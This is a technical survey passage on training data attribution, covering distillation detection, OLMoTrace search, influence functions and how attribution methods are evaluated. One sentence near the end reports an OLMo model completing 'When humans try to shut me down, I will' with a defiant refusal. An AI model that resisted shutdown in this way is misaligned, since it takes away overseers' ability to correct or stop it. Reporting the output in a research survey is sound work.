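In February 2026, Reuters reported on a memo in which OpenAI said DeepSeek had trained its AI by distilling US models. Anthropic published an account of what it calls "distillation attacks", and Google said attackers had sent its Gemini chatbot more than 100,000 prompts to try to clone it. The allegations against Chinese laboratories are disputed.

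According to Rawat and colleagues, who cite these reports, industry providers rely for detection mainly on the requests that reach their services. They look at the details attached to each request, internet addresses that link seemingly separate accounts, and other signs of shared infrastructure. These records can be good evidence that somebody collected answers on a large scale, because thousands of accounts that send similar prompts from connected addresses are unlikely to belong to ordinary customers.

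But request logs can't show what happened to the answers afterwards. Whoever collected them might have used them to train a model, compare products or build a test set, or might have discarded them after finding that they didn't help. The provider also holds the logs, so outsiders have to trust its account of what they contain and who was behind the addresses.

Tests on the student have the opposite weakness, since they can suggest that a teacher's text was in the training data but not who requested it. Agreement between the two kinds of evidence would make a much stronger case, especially if the student reproduced unusual answers that the provider had sent only to the suspicious accounts. To prepare for this, a provider could put a different canary in the answers it sends to each suspicious account. If a canary later turned up in a rival's model, it would connect the training data to that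 account.

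## Matching a model's words to its training text

Canaries, watermarks and reference models help outsiders who can't read a model's training data. If the model is fully open, they can read the data and search it for an answer's words to see where the answer may have come from. The main obstacle is the amount of data. The assistant version of OLMo 2 32B, which Ai2 released before Olmo 3, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

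*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of an OLMo model's training data in a few seconds. When a user chats with the model on Ai2's website, the tool highlights parts of the answer that occur word for word in that data and lists documents that contain them.

### How the search works

OLMoTrace relies on an index called infini-gram, which sorts the training data in an order like a dictionary's. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work, illustrates this with the word "banana". A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end, so the suffixes of "banana" are "banana", "anana", "nana", "ana", "na" and "a". Their alphabetical order is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". A suffix array stores only their starting positions in that order: 5, 3, 1, 0, 4 and 2, counting from zero.

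Every place where "an" occurs now sits in one block of the list. A program can find that block by repeatedly halving the part it still has to search, which takes about 40 steps for OLMo 2's data. But the index takes up a lot of storage, at seven bytes per token according to *Infini-gram* (2024), and Ai2 keeps it on 40 terabytes of solid-state disks.

Suppose a model writes "The lighthouse keeper fed the gulls at dawn." and its entire training data consists of three sentences:

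- "My aunt fed the gulls at noon."
- "The lighthouse keeper fed the stove."
- "We left at dawn."

OLMoTrace first finds the longest run of matching words that starts at each word of the answer. It needs only one lookup for each starting word, rather than searching for "fed", then "fed the", then "fed the gulls", until a search fails. It takes the rest of the answer, "fed the gulls at dawn.", and finds where this would belong in the sorted list, which is between "dawn." and "fed the gulls at noon." Because the list is sorted, one of these two neighbours must share at least as many opening words with the search text as any other entry. The second one shares four words, so the longest match is "fed the gulls at".

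After doing this for every word, the tool drops any run that lies inside a longer one. The remaining runs are the maximal matching spans: "The lighthouse keeper fed the", "fed the gulls at" and "at dawn." A span can't continue past the end of a sentence, or begin or end partway through a word.

Most spans in a real answer are dull, so the second step keeps only the rarest. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of a span's tokens in the training data:

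$$P(\text{span}) = \prod_{t \in \text{span}} p(t)$$

The three sentences have 20 tokens, counting full stops. "At" occurs twice, "dawn" once and the full stop three times, so "at dawn." scores $\frac{2}{20} \cdot \frac{1}{20} \cdot \frac{3}{20}$, or about 1 in 1,300. "Fed the gulls at" scores 1 in 20,000 and "The lighthouse keeper fed the" 1 in 800,000. For an answer of $L$ tokens, OLMoTrace keeps the $\lceil 0.05L \rceil$ spans with the lowest scores. It therefore keeps only "The lighthouse keeper fed the" for this nine-token answer, and would keep 23 spans for an answer of average length.

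Next, the tool retrieves up to ten documents for each span, chosen at random if there are more. It then merges overlapping spans into one highlight, which can mislead users. If the sentence were part of a longer answer and the first two spans both passed the filter, they would see "The lighthouse keeper fed the gulls at" highlighted as a single match, although no document contains those words in a row.

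Finally, OLMoTrace ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula from search engines. For a query $Q$ and a document $D$, the score is

$$\text{BM25}(D, Q) = \sum_{w \in Q} \text{idf}(w)\,\frac{f(w,D)\,(k+1)}{f(w,D) + k\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|D|}{\text{average length}}\right)}$$

Here $f(w,D)$ is the number of times the word $w$ occurs in the document, $|D|$ is the document's length, and $\text{idf}(w)$ is a weight that is larger for words few documents contain. BM25 ignores word order. The constants $k$ and $b$ control how much repetition and length matter. With $k$ at 1.5, a word that occurs once in a document of average length counts 1 and a word that occurs ten times counts about 2.2, so repetition alone can't put a document at the top of the ranking.

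The query combines the user's prompt with the model's answer. If the user had asked for a story about a lighthouse, the sentence about the stove would rank above the one about the aunt.

Liu, Blanton and colleagues timed the tool on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens. Finding the spans and retrieving the documents took 4.46 seconds on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rated the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.82 and the top five averaged 1.50, with 55% of the top five scoring at least 2. In an earlier round, a human expert gave the same documents somewhat higher scores than GPT-4o did. But the researchers also used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the tool, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

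### What a match shows

A match proves that the words were in the training data, without the false positives that occur in membership inference. The user can also read the surrounding text and often visit the original web page. In one of the researchers' examples, the model generates the claim that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace shows pages with those words so that the user can judge whether they are reliable sources.

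Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence for it. In the same paper, they say their approach rests on the heuristic that documents with matching words are "likely to be influential". This is a reasonable first guess for an investigation, but none of their experiments test it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes OLMoTrace as more a retrieval tool than a method of data attribution.

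The relevance scores measure whether a document is about the same subject as the conversation, not whether it supports or influenced the model's answer. The fact-checking article in the Lindqvist case would probably get the highest score, although it contradicted the chatbot's claim and did not influence the chatbot's answer.

### Common phrases, paraphrases and unneeded matches

In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) asked OLMo 2 32B about vicarious trauma, the distress that people can develop from working with trauma victims. The model wrote that it can lead to "similar symptoms such as anxiety, depression, burnout". OLMoTrace found parts of this phrase in documents about nicotine and caffeine, the mental health of doctors, and perfectionism. The matches were correct but almost useless, because when thousands of pages contain a phrase, ten random ones are little evidence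 of where the model learned it, and it may have learned it from all of them.

Short matches can also occur without memorisation. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gave OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages, some from its training data and some not. The model reproduced the next ten tokens about 24% as often for the unseen passages as for the training passages. It can't have memorised text it never trained on, so it must have predicted those tokens from its general knowledge of English and the subject.

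OLMoTrace can also miss a source that the model has paraphrased. If a model learned from a news report that a bridge "collapsed during the morning rush hour" and writes that it "fell while commuters were crossing", OLMoTrace may not find the report. Newer tools allow looser matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for related words, and allows substituted, added or missing words. It usually searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds. But related words can state different facts. SoftMatcha 2 gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of 0.62, although a report that an athlete won bronze doesn't support a claim that they won gold.

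InfiniSearch instead has a language model suggest related terms, such as "compassion fatigue" for vicarious trauma. It looks for documents that combine these terms, then ranks them by meaning. The researchers split one paragraph of OLMo's answer into eleven claims and searched for each. When they added OLMoTrace's documents to the results, the best OLMoTrace document ranked about 85th on average. The top-ranked documents were at least about vicarious trauma, but the test covered only one paragraph, and the ranking depends on another model's relevance estimates.

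A match is hardest to interpret when it is long, relevant and correct, but the model could have produced the same text without it. The OLMoTrace paper shows OLMo solving a competition problem that involves choosing 4 things out of 10. The line that calculates the answer, 210, occurs word for word in the post-training data. The paper presents such matches as a way to learn how models acquire mathematical skills. But the calculation has one right answer and a standard notation, so a model that had learned the method from other examples would probably write the same line.

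Retraining a model without a passage can show whether it had to be trained on that passage to reproduce it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models with up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages that the models could complete exactly from the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of the passages.

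This was mostly because near-copies and shorter pieces of the passages remained in the data, and because some passages followed a pattern such as counting. When the researchers also deleted text that only partly overlapped with a passage, the share fell to about 1%. So the models depended on related training text, but often not on the exact match that a search would have found first.

The same researchers also showed that a search can miss training text that influenced the model. They fine-tuned models on data built to share no run of words above a chosen length with a target text, and the models still learned to reproduce the target. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but a developer could do it to hide a source.

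### How often models repeat their training text

Matching a batch of outputs avoids some of these problems, because the aim is to measure how much a model repeats its training data, not to explain one answer. Ai2 has not published OLMoTrace's full code, so *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) introduces an open version called SimpleTrace. It merges overlapping spans only if the combined text occurs in the data.

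The researchers tested three fully open models, including Olmo 3 32B, and counted outputs that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training data. The threshold matters because short overlaps are common. Even their own prompts, which they had checked were not in the data, contained matches of 6.5 to 8 tokens on average.

| What the model received | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more |
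|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence from an unseen source close to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt at all | 1.9–41.4% |

The 41.4% figure is for Olmo 3. Without a prompt, it mostly produced coding exercises and code, while another of the models produced licences and web-page templates. Such text occurs many times in the data, and authors rarely worry about models reproducing it. But duplication doesn't explain all of the copying, because two of the models also produced long passages that occur only once in their data. They did so at least as often without a prompt as when given the start of a training document.

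These were base models, which had not been through post-training, so the figures may not apply to chatbots. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) compared chatbots' answers to ordinary requests with a ten-terabyte snapshot of the web. According to Barmina and colleagues' summary, up to 15% of the chatbots' text lay in strings of 50 or more characters that also occurred in the snapshot. Fifty characters is only about ten words, and the matches include phrases like "with a lid or cheesecloth secured with a rubber b", cut off in the middle of "band". Someone writing a pickle recipe could produce that phrase without copying it, so the 15% can't be treated as the share of text that was plagiarised.

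### Renamed code and one-word verdicts

A programmer who asks a model for code may need to know whether the code came from a project whose licence requires credit. Exact matching works poorly for this because models change names to fit the user's program. If a function in the training data adds up a variable called `total` and the model calls it `invoice_sum`, the match breaks everywhere the name appears, even though the rest of the code is the same.

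In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) measured how renaming affects code matching. They took fragments from a public collection of code, replaced some of the repeated names with random strings, and checked how high each tool ranked the original among 100,000 candidates. A tool scored 100% if it always ranked the original first and 50% if it always ranked it second.

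Their own method first picks the 100 candidates most similar to the fragment in overall content. It then compares fingerprints computed from short runs of characters scattered through the code, so a changed name affects only the fingerprints around it. For fragments of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a changed name, OLMoTrace did better, scoring 26.1% to their method's 10.5%. At 60 tokens, roughly a small function, their method scored 89.6% and OLMoTrace 44.3%.

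The comparison may be slightly uneven, since the researchers describe OLMoTrace's fragments as renamed but appear to take their own method's scores from a test in which they renamed only half. But their method lost only four points on average when they made renaming six times as likely, so the difference in renaming can't explain a 45-point gap. More importantly, no model generated these fragments. The test measures how well each tool finds a known original, and Gurioli and colleagues say that finding a similarity with their method doesn't establish that a model memorised the code. They left out more heavily rewritten code because it may not have a single source.

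Exact matching also works poorly when the important part of an answer is very short. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave OLMo 2 32B moral dilemmas and asked it to reason step by step, explain itself and decide whether an action was permissible. They traced 26,382 of its English answers and found that only about 3.1% of the tokens matched training text. Of the matching tokens, 86% were in the intermediate reasoning, 12% in the explanation and about 1% in the decision.

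Farid and colleagues take this as evidence that the model draws general patterns from its training data rather than reproducing memorised verdicts. They may be right, and correct and incorrect answers did contain equal amounts of matching text. But a verdict takes only a word or two, too few to form a rare span, so memorising one would barely change the amount of matching text found. The search also kept at most one span for every 20 tokens, which lowers the overall figure, and some matches were just formatting such as "Step 1:" or words repeated from the prompt.

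### Finding the document that supports an answer

In *DataDignity* (2026), Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier of Microsoft aimed instead to find the document that contains the fact in an answer, even if the wording differs. To know the right document in advance, they needed facts that models could have learned from only one place, so they made some up. Their collection, FakeWiki, has 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented people, places and events. Language models wrote the articles, and the researchers filtered out titles that seemed to refer to something real.

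Each article also comes in several versions. Some are paraphrases, and others put the same facts into a different setting. The most useful are decoys, called anti-documents. If an article says that an invented botanist died in a particular harbour town, its decoy describes the same botanist in much the same words but leaves out the town or names another one. A search tool that matches only the topic will rank the decoy as highly as the article.

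The researchers trained nine open-weight models further on FakeWiki, then asked them five short questions about each article. They also disguised the questions, for example by putting them into a role-play, surrounding them with irrelevant text or phrasing them indirectly. For each answer, a search method ranked the documents, and it succeeded if its top ten included the original article or a version that kept the facts.

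| Type of question | Best existing method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Many words replaced | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| Indirect | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

The first column gives the result of whichever of eleven existing methods worked best for each model and type of question, which makes it a demanding comparison. The new method is a small network that learns to give answers and their supporting documents similar numerical representations. It is trained to distinguish the right document from decoys and other near misses. Li and colleagues tested it on articles it had not been trained on, though these came from the same collection as the training articles.

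An average of 52% means the method failed to put a supporting document in its top ten for almost half of the answers. It also had only thousands of articles to choose from, while OLMo 2's training data has about 900,000 times as many documents as FakeWiki has articles. The method also needs many answers with known sources to learn from, which nobody has for an ordinary training set.

The test measures support, not cause, although the paper's title calls this "training data attribution". The models trained on both the originals and the paraphrases, so a model might have learned the botanist's harbour town mainly from a paraphrase, and the method would still get full credit for returning the original. Li and colleagues describe a high rank as evidence of support, "not a definitive causal claim about model training or generation".

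## Estimating which training examples caused an output

The article on the invented botanist caused the model's answer if the model would have answered differently had it been trained without the article. Researchers use data attribution to try to estimate this without retraining the model for each article.

The simplest version leaves out one example. Let $z$ be that example and $q$ a query, meaning a text whose probability we care about, such as a question followed by the model's answer. Write $L$ for the loss, $\theta^*$ for the weights after training on everything, and $\theta_{-z}$ for the weights after training without $z$. The leave-one-out influence of $z$ on $q$ is

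$$I_{\text{LOO}}(z, q) = L(q, \theta_{-z}) - L(q, \theta^*)$$

A positive value means that the answer becomes less probable without $z$, so $z$ supported the answer. The value is the effect $\Delta(S)$ defined earlier, for a single example and a single training run. An example with a value near zero may still be relevant, because another page may state the same fact.

### The influence function

Influence functions come from robust statistics, where Frank Hampel studied in 1974 how much one observation can change an estimate. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017. The derivation here follows *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026).

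Suppose training finds the weights with the lowest average loss on $n$ examples. Instead of deleting $z$ at a stroke, imagine turning its importance up or down by a small amount $\epsilon$:

$$\theta_\epsilon = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i, \theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon$ to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to $-1/n$ cancels $z$ completely. At the lowest point the gradient is zero, and it has to stay zero as $\epsilon$ changes, so the weights must move to compensate. Differentiating that condition at $\epsilon = 0$ gives

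$$H \frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla^2 L(z_i, \theta^*)$$

$H$ is the Hessian, a table of how fast the gradient for each weight changes as each other weight moves. Solving for the movement, setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$ and multiplying by the query's gradient gives the influence function:

$$I(z, q) \approx \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(q, \theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

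The last factor, $\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$, is the gradient of the loss on $z$ with respect to the weights. At the end of training, the gradients of all the examples cancel out, so removing one leaves an imbalance. The inverse Hessian converts this imbalance into a change in the weights, and the query's gradient converts that into a change in the query's loss. The factor $1/n$ appears because each example is one of $n$ in the average training loss.

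The Hessian matters because some weights are much easier to move than others. Suppose example A has a gradient for a weight with curvature 100, and example B has one for a weight with curvature 1. Multiplying each by the query's gradient gives 10 for A and 1 for B, so A looks ten times as influential. Dividing by the curvature gives 0.1 for A and 1 for B. B is now ten times as influential, because changing A's weight would raise the loss on the other examples much more than changing B's.

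### A model with one parameter

The smallest possible model is a single number $\theta$ fitted to the data 2, 4 and 9, with half the squared difference as the loss:

$$L(z, \theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$$

The best fit is the mean, 5. Each example's gradient is $\theta - z$, so the three gradients at the best fit are 3, 1 and −4, which sum to zero. The curvature is 1.

Removing the 9 moves the mean from 5 to 3. The influence formula predicts a movement of $\frac{1}{3} \times (-4)$, or −1.33, which gives 3.67. This movement is too small because the formula uses the curvature of all three examples, although only two remain. The exact movement is larger by a factor of $n/(n-1)$, here 1.5. With a million examples the factor would be 1.000001, so this error is negligible when removing a single example from a large dataset, but it returns when removing a third of the data.

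For a query of 6, the loss is 0.5 when the estimate is 5 and 4.5 when the estimate is 3, so removing the 9 raises the loss by 4.0. The formula predicts an increase of $\frac{1}{3} \times (-1) \times (-4)$, or 1.33. Part of the error comes from predicting that the estimate falls only to 3.67 instead of 3, which would raise the loss by 2.22. The rest comes from treating the loss as a straight line, when it gets steeper as the estimate moves away from 6.

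| Example removed | New estimate | True change in loss on the query | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | −0.375 | −1.00 |
| 4 | 5.5 | −0.375 | −0.33 |
| 9 | 3 | +4.00 | +1.33 |

The formula gets all the signs right, including that of the 9, the example that supports the query. But it rates the 2 as three times as harmful as the 4, although removing either has the same effect. Without the 2, the estimate overshoots the query by as much as it falls short without the 4.

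### Making the formula affordable

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, which is too large to store or invert. Practical methods differ mainly in what they use in place of the Hessian. Many also compress each gradient by multiplying it by a matrix of random +1s and −1s, which makes it far shorter while roughly preserving the products that the formula needs.

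Gradient similarity ignores curvature and compares the two gradients directly. It takes the least compute of the methods, and it would rank A above B in the example above. TracIn, a related method, adds up such comparisons across several training checkpoints.

TrackStar estimates curvature from the compressed gradients. It measures how their entries vary together, across both the training examples and the queries, and gives less weight to directions in which gradients are usually large. It also scales every gradient to the same length, so that a few examples with huge gradients don't rank first for every query. The score is a similarity between −1 and 1, not a predicted change in loss.

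K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the curvature within each layer and ignores interactions between layers. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature table would have about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. At each token, the gradient of the layer's weights is the product of two shorter lists, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. K-FAC assumes that these two lists vary independently, so it can replace the full table with two 4,096 by 4,096 tables, which have about 34 million entries in total. EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and makes another pass over the data to measure the curvature along each more accurately.

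This has made the scores feasible for very large models. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran gradient similarity, K-FAC and EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion weights, using four specialised processors. But they scored only 512 training sequences per run, while a real training set has billions of documents.

### Where neural networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the training examples' pulls on the model's parameters cancel out. Developers rarely train a neural network long enough for this to happen, so some imbalance usually remains even before anyone removes an example.

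The derivation also requires the loss to curve upwards in every direction, like a bowl, but a neural network's loss is nearly flat in many directions and curves downwards in others. The formula divides by the curvature, so a curvature of 0.001 multiplies an example's pull by 1,000, and a curvature of zero makes the result undefined. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to every curvature. With damping of 0.1, the factor of 1,000 falls to about 10.

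Damping changes what the influence formula estimates. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026), Juhan Bae and others showed that practical influence calculations can estimate something other than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. Roughly, they estimate how the finished model would change if someone nudged it away from the example while keeping it close to its current weights and predictions. This estimate is meaningful, but it leaves out the example's effects earlier in training.

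The formula also treats the trained model as the only one the data could have produced, but the result depends on the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from influence functions, TracIn and another gradient method, TRAK, vary considerably when only the order of the data changes. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes estimating how an example changes the distribution of outcomes over many runs. Some examples change that distribution drastically but hardly affect the average. The paper also derives influence functions without assuming a bowl-shaped loss, which justifies the formula better for many runs than for any single run.

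### One passage, measured directly

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single passage by repeating the training. They trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, in four groups that used the same eight random seeds. Models with the same seed were identical until step 200 of 9,536, when one of the 256 rows of text in the batch differed between groups. In the first group, this row included a 194-token passage about an invented person called Gizmo Harrington. In the second, it included a similar passage about Jimmie Nicol, whose name occurs four times in the training data. The third group received random characters, and the fourth kept the original row.

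Fifty steps later, the models trained on each passage predicted it better than the models trained on the other passage, for all eight seeds. Their loss was 0.039 lower on the Harrington passage and 0.044 lower on the Nicol passage. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either difference.

There may still have been an effect. With eight seeds, the experiment could reliably detect only final differences of at least about 0.025 for one passage and 0.079 for the other. Banaei and colleagues inserted documents much later in the training of a larger model and found an average effect of 0.022, which this experiment could easily have missed.

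Replacing the row also moved the final weights by 44% of the distance between two models trained with different seeds, but barely changed the loss on other text. A training example can therefore have a large effect on a model's weights but little effect on its behaviour.

### The linear datamodeling score

The effect of one example is hard to measure, so researchers usually test attribution methods on large groups of examples. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

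1. The researchers draw $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, each containing, say, half of the examples.
2. They retrain the model on each subset, ideally several times with different seeds, and record the average loss $F_q(S_m)$ on each query.
3. They predict that loss from the influence scores by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. The sum gets a minus sign, because keeping a helpful example lowers the loss.
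4. For each query, they compute Spearman's correlation $\rho$ between predictions and results, then average over all $Q$ queries.

$$G_q(S) = -\sum_{z \in S} I(z, q), \qquad \text{LDS} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \rho\big(G_q(S_m),\, F_q(S_m)\big)$$

A score of 1 means the method put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means its predictions were unrelated to the results. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for example, uses 100 subsets, each containing half of a small collection of Wikipedia text. Because only the order counts, a method can score 1 even if it underestimates every effect by a factor of three, as the influence formula did when the 9 was removed from the mean.

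Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that randomness in retraining makes methods look worse than they are. If $\lambda$ is the variance due to the random seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset, and the researchers retrain $R$ times per subset, then

$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda / R}}$$

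This holds exactly for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and approximately for Spearman's. Vary and colleagues estimated a typical $\lambda$ of 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, so a true correlation of 0.50 would be measured as 0.42 with one retraining per subset. For a small image classifier $\lambda$ was 3.43, and the same true correlation would be measured as 0.24. Retraining at least twice on each subset makes it possible to estimate the noise from the differences between runs and subtract it. This correction reproduced a standard score based on five seeds with two to five times fewer retrainings.

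Scores for pre-training are still very low. In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on models with up to 1.38 billion weights, using 256 subsets and 500 queries. On their model with 897 million weights, a method based on word overlap scored 0.09, the gradient method LoGRA scored 0.11, and their own method, which doesn't use gradients of the weights, scored 0.16. For each subset, their method learns a small correction to the model's outputs that imitates extra training on that subset. It then finds the few examples that best explain the corrections.

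Noise alone is unlikely to explain such low correlations. To reduce a true correlation of 0.9 to 0.16, the seed variance remaining after averaging over retrainings would have to be about 30 times the variance from the data.

In one of the paper's examples, an OLMo model continued the words "When humans try to shut me down, I will" with a defiant refusal. The method traced the refusal to advice for federal contractors on preparing for a US government shutdown. The method's correlations are too low to establish that this document caused the refusal, though the shared wording makes the link look plausible.

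### Following the training run

Another family of methods follows an example's effect through the training run instead of looking only at the finished model. Suppose the training program leaves $z$ out of the batch at step $s$ and changes nothing else. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, by Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), gives the standard approximation for the resulting change in loss after $T$ steps:

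$$I_s(z, q) \approx \eta_s\, \nabla L(q, \theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla L(z, \theta_s)$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the size of step $t$, $H_t$ is the curvature at that step, and the $I$ inside the product is the identity matrix. The right-hand factor is the effect of $z$ on the weights when the model trained on it, and the product shows how later steps alter that effect. With a single weight, a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each later step keeps 90% of the effect, so about 12% is left after 20 steps. If the curvature is −1, the effect grows by 10% per step and is nearly seven times as large after 20 steps.

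The approximation requires a record of the training run, but it doesn't assume that training converged or that the loss is bowl-shaped. SOURCE reduces the computation by dividing the run into a few segments and treating the gradients and curvature as roughly constant within each. MAGIC computes the exact derivative for that run by going back through every training update.

Deng and colleagues found that many methods wrongly assume plain gradient steps, as the formula above does. Most developers use AdamW, which rescales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients. When the researchers accounted for AdamW, the rank correlation between predicted and true effects rose from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84 for GPT-2, depending on the step size. For a Llama model with a billion weights, it rose from 0.16–0.33 to 0.28–0.67. The estimates were best with small steps and short runs, because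 each step adds an error.

Some of the most impressive results also come from short runs. When Liu and colleagues repeated a GPT-2 run with single training sequences removed, the corrected method's estimates had a correlation of 0.845 with the true effects, and MAGIC's had a correlation of 0.833. That run had only 16 steps, with 512 sequences in batches of 32.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, tested MAGIC on a complete training run. They trained small models on web text and synthetic arithmetic, then checked whether the models could add and then multiply, an order that never appeared in the training data. For a model with 86 million weights, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% per step as MAGIC worked backwards through the run. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than $10^{50}$, and 45% of the scores became too large for the computer to represent. Limiting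 the growth produced finite scores, but their LDS was 0.17–0.22, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

MAGIC worked very well over short stretches of training. In four 100-step windows from a larger model's run, its LDS was between 0.86 and 0.99, while a simple gradient comparison at one checkpoint scored near zero.

Even the accurate rankings applied only to the training run they came from. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, the batch size or the type of update, the new ranking of the same blocks of text was almost unrelated to the old one, with correlations below 0.09. The model remained most sensitive to the same kinds of data, however. After all the worked examples were removed over eight passes through the data, it solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 after the same amount of data was removed at random. The worked examples probably mattered partly because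 they had the same format as the test.

### Influence scores against a word search

In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues were the first to apply influence functions to large language models, using the EK-FAC approximation. According to a summary by Sindlinger and colleagues, Grosse's team examined the top-ranked passages and concluded that surface features mattered more than meaning. In 2025, Laura Ruis and colleagues used the same approximation on models with 7 and 35 billion weights. Documents that supported a fact ranked among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

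Also in 2025, Tyler Chang and colleagues found that BM25 was better than their own method, TrackStar, at retrieving documents that state a fact. BM25 only counts words and never uses the model, so it can't measure influence. The comparison therefore couldn't show which method was better at finding causes. To test that, researchers need cases in which they know which text caused the output.

### Removing the evidence and looking for it

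Sindlinger and colleagues created such cases in November 2026. They removed a set of sentences from the training data, retrained the model, and kept only the test items that the original model got right and the retrained model got wrong. They then computed influence scores for the original model and counted how many of the ten top-ranked sentences came from the removed set.

The study's GPT-2-style models were trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of freely licensed text. Part of the study covered four grammatical phenomena. A parser labelled every sentence, and a filter removed those that contained the phenomenon being tested. Each test item was a pair such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and the model passed if it assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

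The other part covered facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For these, the researchers also trained a model on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. A model counted as having learned a fact if it ranked the right answer first in three different phrasings. For each learned fact, the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both names in it, and sentences that mentioned only one if that name was not too common.

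They scored a sample of 5 million sentences, plus the sentences relevant to each fact. Most results use a contrast, which is a sentence's influence on the correct test sentence minus its influence on the wrong one. This cancels influence from anything the two test sentences share. The table gives results for the largest training sets, and its last two columns show how many of the ten top-ranked sentences came from the removed text.

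| Removed text | Accuracy before and after removal | Best influence method | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 98.1% → 91.3% | 86% | Lower |
| Words that need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore") | 86.0% → 54.0% | At most 51% | Lower |
| Questions of the type "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% → 44.5% | At most 51% | About the same |
| Reflexives ("The boy hurt himself") | 75.0% → 49.9% | 30% | 100% |
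| Facts, freely licensed text | 18.8% → 15.1% | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% → 17.3% | 26% | Lower |

K-FAC was the best method for all four grammatical phenomena and was close behind TrackStar, the best method for facts. Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest. Even 26% on facts is far better than chance, because ten random sentences out of 5 million would almost never include one about the right pair of names.

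BM25 scored perfectly on reflexives because the two test sentences differ only in a word such as "himself". With the contrast, BM25 searches only for that word, and the filter had removed the sentences that contain it. For facts, the contrast makes BM25 search only for the answer, such as "France", so it can't distinguish sentences about Paris and France from other sentences about France. BM25 did much better on facts without the contrast.

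Many of the sentences that counted as misses were still relevant. For reflexives, these included sentences like "The boy hurt his knee", which also match a pronoun to "boy". They may well have helped the model learn the rule. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study by William Dai and others, which found that removing influential sentences of this indirect kind lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of sentences at random.

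For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two names, and 19% mentioned both. About 22% of the top sentences were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." This pattern overlaps with the first but looks more like a flaw in the method. The researchers attribute it to scaling all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name in a very short text more weight.

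The facts were also difficult to remove. By the paper's figures, the Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts tested, and it lost 261 of them when the sentences were removed. It could still answer about 400, perhaps because it guessed from related facts or learned the answers from sentences the filter missed. The researchers trained with only one seed, so some of the 261 losses may be due to chance.

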